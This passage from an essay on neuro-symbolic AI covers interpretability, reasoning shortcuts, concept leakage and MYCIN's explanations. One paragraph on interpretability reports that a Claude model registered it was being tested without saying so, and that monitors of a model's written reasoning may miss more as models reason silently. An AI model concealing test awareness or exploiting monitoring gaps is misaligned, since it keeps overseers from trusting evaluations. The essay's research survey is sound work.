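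Several people who replied to Wentworth accepted his point about labels but thought his title went too far. One proposed counting the unlabelled parts. If a probabilistic model needs five and a network needs 5,000 for the same task, the probabilistic model is easier to understand, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can understand either. This commenter suggested the more defensible title "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too". Another said that the important word in "deep learning" is "learning". People who write a model by hand decide what each part means and make it behave that way, and they could do the same with a small neural network. On this view, Pearl's diagram is clear because a person designed it, whatever its notation. A hybrid is a mixed case because a person usually writes the rule but training shapes the symbols.

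Wentworth also underrates how much a hybrid helps with testing. The car's engineer knows which number is supposed to mean "pedestrian", and she can see from the rule everything that number affects. She can collect a thousand street scenes, half of them with pedestrians, and check how well the number matches what is in each scene. With an ordinary network, she would first have to find the relevant neurons and work out what they influence. Koh and colleagues' probes, for example, recovered clinical concepts from an ordinary network less accurately than their bottleneck models predicted them.

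So Wentworth refutes the idea that symbols are readable simply because they are explicit. A hybrid's labels are still definite claims that people can test, but experiments have found hybrids that give correct answers even though their labels fail the test.

### Rules too large to read

Correct labels would not help much if there were too many rules. Lipton doubted that people can always work through rule lists and decision trees, and said that large ones could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

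In an extreme case, some neural networks can be converted into rules that reproduce them exactly but are too numerous to be useful. If a network's neurons turn negative sums into zero, each neuron is either off or passes on its weighted sum. Once a reader knows which neurons are off for a particular image, the rest of the calculation reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs. A programmer could rewrite the whole network as rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, use this sum". But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these never occur, but the rest would still be far too many to read.

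Linear models can also be hard to interpret, because they often need elaborate inputs that experts construct by hand to match a network's accuracy. A network might work directly from a patient's hourly blood pressure, while a linear model might need the trend over six hours divided by the usual variation. Each weight is easy to find, but it applies to a quantity that few people understand intuitively. Lipton cites a study of hospital records in which he and two colleagues found that linear models could approach a neural network's performance only by giving up intuitive inputs.

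These arguments limit what hybrids can offer without defeating the case for them. Nobody could read all of Cyc's 25 million axioms, but a patient reader can check an argument of a hundred steps. That reader learns why Cyc reached one conclusion, and very little about how the other axioms will affect the next case. An auditor who has to approve the whole system is therefore in a much worse position than a user who questions one answer. Experiments with readers are needed to determine how long a list of rules people can follow in practice.

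Designers can also keep the rules short. One version of NeSyFOLD trains the network so that only a few filters respond strongly to each type of scene. According to Sawant and Krejčí, this often makes the extracted rules more than 60% smaller without reducing classification accuracy.

### Whether the world is too complicated to write down

Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on AI safety have often complained that modern AI consists of "giant inscrutable matrices", and some have urged researchers to look for something easier to understand. A matrix is a table of numbers, and a single block measuring 4,096 by 512 by 1,024 holds more than two billion of them. The pseudonymous author 1a3orn replies in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that an easier alternative probably does not exist, because most of the difficulty comes from what the models have to represent.

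A network trained on pictures builds up detectors for lines, then curves, eyes and faces. A model trained on everything people have written has to deal with anything they can discuss, including things that never existed. 1a3orn thinks it obvious that no other kind of model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would be simpler. Matrices may even be the most readable of the known routes to general intelligence. Engineers can copy every weight exactly, and the calculation proceeds in fixed steps, whereas neurons in a brain fire at irregular times and measuring the strength of one connection can be a major undertaking.

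Wyeth (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an essay he describes as speculation with some mathematical support. He thinks a fairly short and clear program could learn to be intelligent, but would come to look like noise as it learned and modified itself. One of his reasons is a theorem by Shane Legg about programs that predict the next item in a sequence. In the theorem, the complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

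The idea of the proof is simple. Take any predictor p that a computer can run. Build a sequence of 0s and 1s by asking p for its next prediction and always writing down the other digit. The predictor gets every digit wrong, so it never learns this sequence. But anyone who has p can produce the sequence by adding a short instruction to flip each prediction, so its complexity is at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the complexity of p and c is a constant. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore satisfy

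K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can handle every pattern up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Wyeth applies this to language models. The program that trains a model is fairly simple, but the finished model that people use is enormously complicated and can pick up new patterns from the text it is given.

Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no best program. For any program that solves such a problem, another solves it much faster on nearly all inputs. A commenter who sketched the proof explained that the faster programs can save time by storing results that the slower ones have to calculate. Some of those results may be impossible to prove, so a faster program may contain facts for which nobody can give a reason.

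Another commenter on the essay asked whether the source code of an intelligent program would include the fact that tyres are usually black. If it included every fact of that kind, the code would be as complicated as the world. If it did not, the code would have to define a process for learning such facts. That process might be clear and simple, but so was the process that produced GPT-3.

These arguments make it very unlikely that anyone will understand a complete model of the world, whatever its notation. They give less reason to doubt that people can read parts of one. Legg's theorem sets a minimum on how much a capable predictor must contain, but a reader can understand one entry in an encyclopedia however long the whole work is. Wyeth is right that a file compressed as far as possible looks like noise, but designers can choose not to compress a system that far. They can also fix a rule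 so that training cannot change it, as in the car and in DeepProbLog's digit adder.

The world's complexity is therefore a strong argument against a readable general-purpose AI, but a much weaker one against a readable system for one kind of decision. A rule about when to stop a car does not have to cover all of human conversation. Some of the difficulty also comes from the networks themselves. Sawant and Krejčí think the deepest obstacle to decoding them is how they store what they learn. In superposition, a network represents many concepts as overlapping patterns across the same neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A model that stored its concepts separately would be easier to read even if it contained just as much knowledge.

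### Restricting how the system works

A general answer to these objections comes from engineering. People who need secure software usually restrict how they write it, because proving that an arbitrary program is safe can be extremely hard even when the program is tiny. The Collatz procedure, for example, repeatedly halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. It takes ten steps to reach 1 from 26, but 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 on the way. For decades mathematicians could not prove that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

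A child can follow the Collatz rule, but reading it does not show what results it will produce. A designer can avoid such surprises by allowing only rules whose consequences people can work out. The car's rule meets that standard because it runs once for each image and has four cases.

Restrictions can help even when the symbols have no labels. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one participant imagined researchers discovering that a neural network was running a known inference method on a huge diagram like Pearl's. This would be great progress, even if most of the diagram remained a mystery, because they would know how the network combined what it had learned. With a system built on such a diagram, people know this from the start. Someone who does not trust DeepProbLog's digit labels still knows that it multiplies and adds their probabilities correctly. Another participant argued that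 every restriction leaves less room for dangerous computations and less for people to inspect.

A researcher who builds probabilistic models as computer programs went further, arguing that designers can make a system learn only from parts that people understand. The researcher's examples of large but readable models were the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Each may be too complex for one person to understand fully, but all are far more readable than a trained network. The researcher's opponent accepted that the method works for a small model of handwritten characters, but argued that a model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated and that nobody knows how to put English labels on the intuitions a great physicist uses. The opponent thought that such a model would be in "huge trouble" and that a neural network would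 be worse.

The examples support the optimist less than they seem to, because people wrote those programs. Nobody has shown that a machine could learn a program of similar size that is just as readable. Training can also undermine the restrictions. If a network and the stage after it learn together, and training rewards only right answers, the designer's labels can come to encode something other than what they name. Koh and colleagues saw the start of this when they gave little weight to the accuracy of the concepts. Training each part separately for a job that people have defined makes this less likely, though one participant in the discussion warned that it might greatly reduce performance.

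### Reading the network instead

Another way to deal with opacity is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers train an ordinary network and then decode it. If this worked well, it would remove much of the reason for building hybrids. It would also support part of Marcus's case, since the researchers are looking for named concepts and steps that people can follow. But their success would not show that anyone could have written the readable version directly. Some programs are easy to understand but very hard to find, and training a network may be the only practical way to find them.

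Sawant and Krejčí warn that rules extracted from a neural network in many cases approximate the boundary between its answers and do not describe the computation behind them. One of their examples classifies an image as a bathroom if it contains no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. This rule might work well on photographs of rooms, but on its own it would also classify a beach as a bathroom. A reader could not tell from the rule whether the original network had the same weakness.

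If a company runs the original network and displays the extracted rules beside each answer, the rules are a post-hoc explanation. If it replaces the network's final layers with the rules, the trace is faithful to that last step, and any loss of accuracy is easy to measure. The labels on the filters need checking in both cases.

Researchers have had the most success decoding the computation itself on narrow tasks. For instance, they have found the parts of language models that continue a repeated pattern and confirmed their role by changing them and observing the effect. According to Sawant and Krejčí, most of the detailed work concerns small models or artificial tests, and explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small is still far from explaining how a leading model plans or deceives. A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that separates overlapping patterns into more distinct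 features. It can show which concepts are present at some point in a model, but not necessarily what later layers do with them. It may also split one concept into several features or merge several concepts into one feature, and a leading model might need hundreds of millions of features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these methods, including heat maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, where there is nothing to explain. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many areas without allowing for coincidences. The paper argues that researchers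 should treat every explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives.

A hybrid's trace partly avoids this problem because it records rules the program really applied. But if someone attached the car's rule to an untrained network, the system would print equally neat traces, even though a score such as 0.9 for "red light" would be meaningless. Only tests of the network would expose the fault.

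Two of the largest interpretability teams have given up complete decoding of models as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it would work directly on safety problems and measure progress by results. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey writes that the need to see inside models has meanwhile become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Investigations of harmful behaviour, such as attacks on real computer systems, also often depend on what was happening inside the model at the time.

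Anthropic has had more success with tools that describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. One turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward readable or faithful descriptions, but in tests on three Claude models the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention it, and the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses monitors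 based on such tools, but they are not reliable enough to be its main defence.

These descriptions are easier to read than most traces, and they can cover subjects for which nobody has written rules. But a fluent description may be wrong. An investigator can use one as a lead and look for other evidence, while a loan applicant given one as the reason for a rejection would have no way to check it.

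Some researchers think the field has become too pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons already have a meaning that people can understand. He estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses he and his colleagues examined in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and better-designed networks, and thinks that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with a single idea and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy",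 and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two. Another Goodfire study supports him. It found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%, as the pseudonymous author testingthewaters (2026) reports in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. The author also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

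If Cammarata is right, the premise that people cannot inspect a neural network without a symbolic component becomes much weaker, and hybrids will have to compete with decoded networks on cost and convenience. Still, a list of what each neuron responds to does not explain a decision, because that also requires knowing how the neurons work together. Even the choice between "like" and "likes" involved about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

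A hybrid would make this work easier. To explain why an ordinary network stopped a car, researchers would have to follow the computation from the pixels to the brake. In the hybrid, the rule already explains why detecting a red light leads to braking, so they could concentrate on what makes the score for "red light" rise and fall.

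## Whether the symbols mean what their labels say

A hybrid that learns from images often gets feedback only on its final answers, and it can reach the right answers with symbols that don't mean what their labels say. The case for hybrids depends on those labels being accurate, so that a symbol labeled "pedestrian" scores high when a pedestrian is in view and low otherwise.

In a simple example of the problem from Marra and colleagues, a network is given images of three handwritten digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule every time by classifying every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

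### Right answers from wrong symbols

Researchers call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. The formal definition in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* applies to hybrids whose rules are known in advance. The network has learned a reasoning shortcut if it meets two conditions:

1. It gives the correct training answers the highest probability that any setting of its weights could give them.
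2. Its probabilities for the concepts differ from the true ones.

The first condition excludes ordinary mistakes, which longer training or more examples would reduce. Once a network has learned a shortcut, its answers are already correct, so training has no error to correct.

The same paper shows how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let g be what is really in the image, such as "red light, no pedestrian", let α(g) be what the network reports, and let β be the rule. The network's answers are all correct if

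β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the training data. A network that always reports the truth passes this test, and any other α that passes is a shortcut. The count assumes that each image settles which concepts are present and that the concepts settle the answer. It also leaves out networks that hedge between several reports.

The car may go only when there is no red light and no pedestrian, so the network has to report that combination correctly. The other three combinations all require a stop, so the network can report each of them as any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible assignments. One is intended and the other 26 are shortcuts, even if the training data contain every combination. In general, if M combinations lead to the same answer, they multiply the count by Mᴹ. A rule that gives many situations the same answer therefore does very little to fix what the symbols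 mean.

### Four sums and three ways to read them

In a small example that can be worked out completely, a network reads one image of a digit at a time and may label it anything from 0 to 4. Its training data contain only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

The first sum forces the network to read a 0 as 0, and the second then forces it to read a 1 as 1. Suppose it reads a 2 as x. To get the other sums right, it must read a 3 as 5 − x and a 4 as 6 − x. No label is higher than 4, so x must be 2, 3 or 4.

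| Images of 2, 3 and 4 read as | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | New sum: 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

More pictures of these four sums would not help, however many were added, because all three readings fit every one of them. Extra pictures make the network better at telling the shapes apart, but which label it gives each shape depends on which sums are in the data. Adding one new kind of sum, such as 2 + 2 = 4, would be enough, because x would then have to be 2.

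Only "0" is certain, because the symbol "1" is ambiguous too. All three readings correctly assign "1" to an image of 1, but the last also assigns it to an image of 3, so someone who finds a "1" in the trace can't be sure which digit the image shows.

In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of hybrid on these four sums. One used DeepProbLog, one used semantic loss, and one used Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. All three got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. On other sums of the same five digits, they got nearly all the answers wrong.

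### When the data are complete

The four sums leave out most pairs of digits, but hybrids can also learn shortcuts from complete data. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* tested the same three kinds of hybrid on two tasks with complete data. In one, the system had to say whether the number of 1s among three bits was odd. In the other, it had to add two handwritten digits after training on all possible pairs. For each kind of hybrid and each task, the researchers collected 30 trained networks with nearly perfect answers. Every network learned a shortcut on the first task, and between 83% and 100% did on the second.

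These networks processed the whole input at once, so a network could label images of 3 and 4 as "4, 3" and still get the sum right. When the researchers built the networks to process each bit or digit separately, the share of networks with shortcuts fell to zero on both tasks.

Getting every sum right can force a network to label digits correctly if it reads one image at a time. Such a network must give both images in a pair of 7s the same label, and two equal digits that add up to 14 must both be 7. DeepProbLog's original digit adder reads one image at a time, so complete training data would fix the meaning of its symbols. This does not hold for symmetrical rules. If the task is to say whether two bits differ, a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still answer correctly every time.

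A network that reads each image separately can still learn the wrong meanings when its training data are incomplete. In another test, the training data contained 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. The networks could swap even and odd digits and still get the sums right, since 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 both make 12. The researchers scored answers and symbols with F1, which combines the share of a model's reports that are right with the share of true cases it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100. The three kinds of hybrid scored between 85 and 99 on sums and below 1 on digits.

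Street scenes are harder to divide than pairs of digits, because a pedestrian can appear almost anywhere in the image. The researchers trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images labelled by people for 21 concepts, such as red lights and obstacles. They chose DeepProbLog because it guarantees that every action obeys the traffic rules, given the concepts it reports. It scored 71 on actions and 39 on concepts.

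Shortcuts explain only part of that gap, because some concepts are hard to recognize in a photograph. Even the best system in the comparison, which learned from concept labels, had a concept score of only 62. DeepProbLog reached 60 when it was trained with concept labels, so about 20 points of its shortfall came from training on actions alone.

### The car in an emergency

Suppose the car's network has learned to report a red light whenever it sees either a red light or a pedestrian. On an otherwise empty road with one pedestrian and no traffic light, it assigns "red light" a probability of 0.95 and "pedestrian" 0.05. The probability of a stop is 1 − 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.95, so the car stops as it should. But a passenger reading the trace would find the wrong reason for the stop, a red light instead of the pedestrian.

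Now an ambulance service installs the same network with a new rule that, in an emergency, the vehicle may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. Stopping depends on "pedestrian" alone, so the probability of stopping falls to 0.05 and the ambulance drives on. The program applies the new rule correctly, and the rule itself is correct. The fault is in the network and was there from the beginning, but under the old rule it never changed what the car did.

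Errors in what the symbols mean carry over to their other uses. Marconato and colleagues describe developers who later teach the network to recognize stop signs, which it may then confuse with red lights because it already muddles those. They also warn that formal verification can prove a car always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is on, but this doesn't protect a pedestrian if the symbol fails to turn on.

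In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) measured the harm caused by reasoning shortcuts. Their test suite, rsbench, contains tasks known to allow them. One task uses computer-generated traffic scenes, which let the researchers control what appears in each picture and then switch to an emergency rule. They compared five models by F1 score, given here on a scale from 0 to 1.

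| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions in the emergency test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP, a pretrained model | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Only the first two models use a written rule that someone could replace, so their drops of 18 and 10 points are the clearest evidence of how much faulty symbols hurt performance. The concept scores of the last two models are less certain because those models report no concepts, and the researchers had to extract them with a separate method that adds its own errors.

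Two of the main reasons for building a hybrid are to read its trace and to reuse its symbols. A shortcut matters for both, though it does no harm to someone who wants only correct answers under a fixed rule.

### Extra information in a concept's value

Labelling the concepts during training removes much of this ambiguity, but it still allows concept leakage, in which a concept's numerical value carries information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose a network scores pedestrians at 0.91 by day and 0.97 by night. Both scores round to a correct "yes", but if the next stage of the system is also learned, it can use the difference to detect darkness and slow the car. The trace would then show "pedestrian" as the reason for the change and contain no record of the darkness.

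Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They gave a system just two concepts, whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. A second stage then tried to tell odd from even among images of the other digits, using only those two values. Both concepts are false for all of these images, so correct yes-or-no values would have carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. The second stage still did better than chance, because the values that stood for "no" varied slightly with the shape of the digit. The obvious remedies reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

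*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), by Margeloiu and colleagues, used heat maps to find which parts of an image affected each concept's value. The highlighted regions did not correspond to anything meaningful about the concept. This evidence is weaker because heat maps can mislead, but it is consistent with Koh and colleagues' finding that their x-ray model graded x-rays slightly less accurately when they gave it the true concepts.

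*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini et al., 2025) measures leakage as how much more a concept's value reveals about the final answer, and about the other concepts, than the true concept would. These scores were good predictors of how a model would respond when somebody corrected its concepts. Parisini and colleagues also found substantial leakage, whatever the settings, in models that represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one.

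A fixed rule gives some protection against leakage. DeepProbLog's rule can only multiply and add the probabilities it receives, so it can't learn to treat 0.91 and 0.97 as a code for day and night. Shortcuts are therefore the main risk for hybrids with fixed rules, while leakage is the main risk for concept bottleneck models, whose second stage is learned.

### Labels, extra tasks and better rules

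The most direct remedy for shortcuts is to have people label the concepts. If the labels cover every concept in every combination, only the intended meanings fit. But the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept, so the 21 concepts in the dashcam images have about two million. A flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the rest wrong.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* reports mixed results from partial labels. In the test with even and odd digits, concept labels alone left DeepProbLog's digit score at 0.1 out of 100. The score rose to 88 when a penalty also pushed the network to use all the digits about equally often. The same combination of labels and penalty brought Logic Tensor Networks to 99 but the semantic loss network only to 42.

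On the dashcam images, adding concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39 to 60 but lowered its action score from 71 to 68. The labels failed for left turns because annotators had wrongly marked the concepts that permit a left turn as absent in many of the images, and the network learned to do the same.

In a less laborious version, people label only a few typical examples of each concept. The network then assigns each new image to the concept whose examples it most resembles. Marconato and colleagues report that this can rule out as many shortcuts as full labelling, provided that the images of each concept form a distinct group. Handwritten digits plausibly meet this condition, but images of an "obstacle" are much less likely to.

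Training on extra tasks helps because wrong symbols then produce wrong answers. The three hybrids in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* scored zero at recognizing digits when they learned only to add a few pairs of digits, 38 to 78 when they learned only to multiply them, and above 98 when they learned to do both. Learning both tasks helps because a sum and a product together determine which two numbers are in a pair, though not which image shows which number. A digit that also appears in a different pair can settle that.

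The choice of the second task matters, because a model trained both to add two digits and to say which is larger can still learn shortcuts. For a car, it may be hard to think of a natural second task that requires telling red lights from pedestrians, though the ambulance's rule would work if the training data included emergencies.

Adding a condition to the rule can sometimes prevent this mislabeling. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding to the car's rules that a light can't be red and green at once. If a pedestrian steps out while the light is green, a network that correctly labels the light green can then no longer label the pedestrian a red light. This fix isn't available for addition, because adding conditions would turn it into a different operation.

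Another approach requires the network to keep enough information in its symbols to redraw the image. This would remove both shortcuts in the four-sum case. One reads 2 and 4 as the same digit and the other does so with 1 and 3, so neither could redraw the originals. But the requirement doesn't stop a network from reporting every red light as a pedestrian and every pedestrian as a red light, because that swap loses no information. In the test with even and odd digits, this requirement alone left all three digit scores at 0.1 or below.

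Marconato and colleagues list ten remedies and the findings on each. Several removed every shortcut from tasks with handwritten digits. Researchers have tried four of the ten, including full concept labels, on the real dashcam images, and none removed every shortcut there.

### Symbols that come with a warning

If shortcuts are hard to prevent, a system might at least signal which of its symbols are doubtful, but ordinary hybrids fail to do this. In the four-sum experiment, DeepProbLog's confidence in its digits differed from their accuracy by 69 percentage points on average. Its confidence in the sums was off by only 2 points, so checking the calibration of the answers would not have revealed the problem with the symbols.

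BEARS, a method from Marconato and colleagues' 2024 paper, trains several networks one after another and averages their concept predictions. Training rewards each network for correct answers and for assigning different concepts from the networks before it. If three networks learned the three possible readings in the four-sum case, they would all label a 0 as "0", but one would label a 2 as "2", another as "3" and the third as "4". A person who saw this disagreement would know not to rely on the system's label for the 2.

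In the experiment, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's gap between confidence and accuracy from 69 points to 37, and from 87 to 38 on the unfamiliar sums. On the dashcam images, the gap for the concepts that govern driving forward and stopping fell from 75 points to 14. A gap of 37 points is still large. BEARS also requires five to ten networks instead of one, and it doesn't determine which reading is correct.

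The warnings from BEARS do show people where their labels would be most useful. On a task with coloured shapes, the researchers started with ten labelled examples and let the system choose which objects a person should label next. With BEARS, 50 more labels raised concept accuracy above 90%. Without it, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, no better than with randomly chosen objects.

Part of the overconfidence arises because the car's inference layer treats "red light" and "pedestrian" as independent, which simplifies the mathematics. If their probabilities are r and p, the chance that the car stops is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p). Suppose training doesn't establish which of the two symbols applies to a person in the road. It would be sensible to treat them as equally likely, with one or the other present. But if r and p are both 0.5, the formula also gives a probability of 0.25 that neither is present,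 so the car stops with a probability of only 0.75. Training penalizes this, and because the formula reaches 1 only if r or p is exactly 1, it pushes the network towards giving one symbol a probability of 1, whether or not that symbol is the right one.

Van Krieken and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this point in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*. A model that treats its concepts as independent can't represent uncertainty over certain combinations of them, so its probabilities can't reveal shortcuts that involve those combinations. BEARS partly avoids the problem by averaging the predictions of several networks. If one network assigns all its probability to a red light and another assigns all of its probability to a pedestrian, both will stop the car, but their average splits the probability evenly between the two symbols.

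A system can also drop the independence assumption and assign probabilities directly to combinations of concepts. Marra and colleagues stress that designers choose this assumption and hybrids don't require it, and they list several methods that do without it. Such a system can represent "one or the other", but it still needs labels or a further task to determine which.

### Symbols from pretrained models

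Pretrained models are more likely than small, specially trained networks to use words as people do. Stein and colleagues took the questions that a trained hybrid got right and a pretrained model got wrong, and checked how often the hybrid had used the correct symbols. It had done so in none of the questions about family relationships, 14% of those about computer-generated scenes, and 16% of those about leaves.

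The pretrained model had failed on these questions, so the figures don't measure how often the trained hybrids used wrong symbols overall. But on these questions, most of the trained hybrids' advantage came from something other than better perception.

Even when the rules are unambiguous, a network can learn to output false symbols if a rule is wrong and training rewards only right answers. In one case, the program for family relationships was incomplete and could not reach the right answer for one text from the true facts. The pretrained model extracted those facts correctly, and the program failed. The trained hybrid output the false statement that Benjamin was the son of Timothy, and the program then produced the right answer.

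Pretrained symbols were also less affected by visual noise. When Stein and colleagues added noise too faint to make the images hard to read, the trained hybrids' accuracy fell by 21 points on handwritten arithmetic and 11 on leaves, while the pretrained models' accuracy fell by 6 points on each.

Using a pretrained model does not guarantee that the symbols mean what their labels say. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a network on top of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. On a puzzle about coloured shapes, the network scored 0.99 for its answers, but the concepts they could extract from it scored only 0.32. They had trained the network on answers and had not used CLIP to identify the concepts by name, so part of the lesson is that a pretrained model should supply the symbols directly. Marra and colleagues add that a system which takes its concept labels from such a model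 also inherits the model's errors. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but a developer still has to check them on the images that the system will process.

### Evidence that symbols can be relied on

Researchers can do some of the checking before training a network. The countrss tool in rsbench turns the counting condition into a logical formula and uses a solver to count the assignments that satisfy it. For a rule that three bits must all be 1, six assignments fit a complete set of examples, one for each order of the bits. For the rule about an odd number of 1s, 24 fit, because flipping any two bits leaves the answer unchanged. With only one training example, the number for that rule rises to 192.

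*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind in the rules. According to Marconato and colleagues, a related procedure can certify that a task allows no shortcuts. A certificate would be strong evidence, but it applies only to the task as written down. It assumes that the rule is correct, each image determines which concepts are present, and the network gets the training answers right.

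The best evidence of what a trained network's symbols mean comes from comparing them with people's labels on images where one symbol should apply without the other. Ordinary traffic is a poor test for the car because pedestrians often cross where the light is red. An engineer should collect scenes with a pedestrian and no red light, and others with a red light and no pedestrian. If "pedestrian" comes on and "red light" stays off in 300 independent scenes of the first kind, she can be 95% confident that the network fails in fewer than about 1% of such scenes, using far fewer labels than training requires.

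An evaluator should check which symbols the network confuses as well as its total score. One measure in rsbench, concept collapse, detects when a network merges several concepts into one, but it misses swapped concepts because each still has its own symbol.

When nobody has labelled the concepts, a developer can train several networks from different random starting points and compare their symbols. If the networks give the same answers but use different symbols, at least one has learned a shortcut. If their symbols match, that is weaker evidence that they learned the intended concepts, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

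Two further tests check how the system uses its symbols. Replacing the network's values with the true ones should not make the answers worse. If it does, the later stage is probably relying on leaked information. Changing the rule, as the ambulance service did, should produce the actions that the new rule requires. The second test is best run in a simulator.

All of these tests depend on people being able to say what the right symbol is. When Stein and colleagues asked people to check a trained hybrid's descriptions of leaves, the respondents had trouble with edge and shape as well as texture. Most of them rejected its description of the leaf's edge in 59% of cases and of its shape in 60%, although its final answers were correct. But they agreed with one another only modestly. If people can't reliably tell a finely toothed edge from a smooth one in a photograph, they can't confirm that a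 network has learned the difference or check a trace that cites the leaf's edge.

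## Whether people can follow the rules

Even if a hybrid's symbols are sound, so that "pedestrian" scores high only when a pedestrian is in view, the trace is useful only if the person reading it can follow it and learn something from it. Some of the best evidence comes from expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s. People wrote these programs' symbols and rules by hand, so any trouble readers had came from the rules, not a neural network. Later experiments measured how well people use small sets of rules and found both benefits and harms.

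### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Under one of its rules, being gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that an organism was *Neisseria*. The 0.8 measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. MYCIN worked backwards from its goals: to identify an organism, it looked for rules that could identify it, then checked whether their conditions held by applying other rules or asking the doctor.

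A doctor using MYCIN could respond to any of its questions by typing "why". In an example from *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, the question is whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types "why", MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts it has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then prints the rule it is trying to apply, under which the organism probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If the doctor types "why" again, MYCIN moves up one level and explains that the category is needed to identify the organism.

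"How" questions work in the other direction, tracing a conclusion back to its source. If the doctor asks how MYCIN has established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program displays the rule that led to this conclusion, with a strength of 0.8. If the doctor asks how it has established that the organism is gram-negative, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question that the doctor answered.

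MYCIN took these answers from a record it built during each consultation, which its designers called the history tree. Each point in the tree was a goal, with the question MYCIN had asked or the rules it had tried. When a rule failed, the tree recorded which condition was not met, so MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. Translating the rules into English was fairly easy because the programmers had built them all from about 60 basic functions, each with a sentence template.

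MYCIN's explanations were faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense because they cited the rules the program had applied. A doctor could also use them to trace any conclusion back to the answers she had given the program. If readable rules are enough for understanding, MYCIN's users should have had few complaints.

### Reasons that the rules left out

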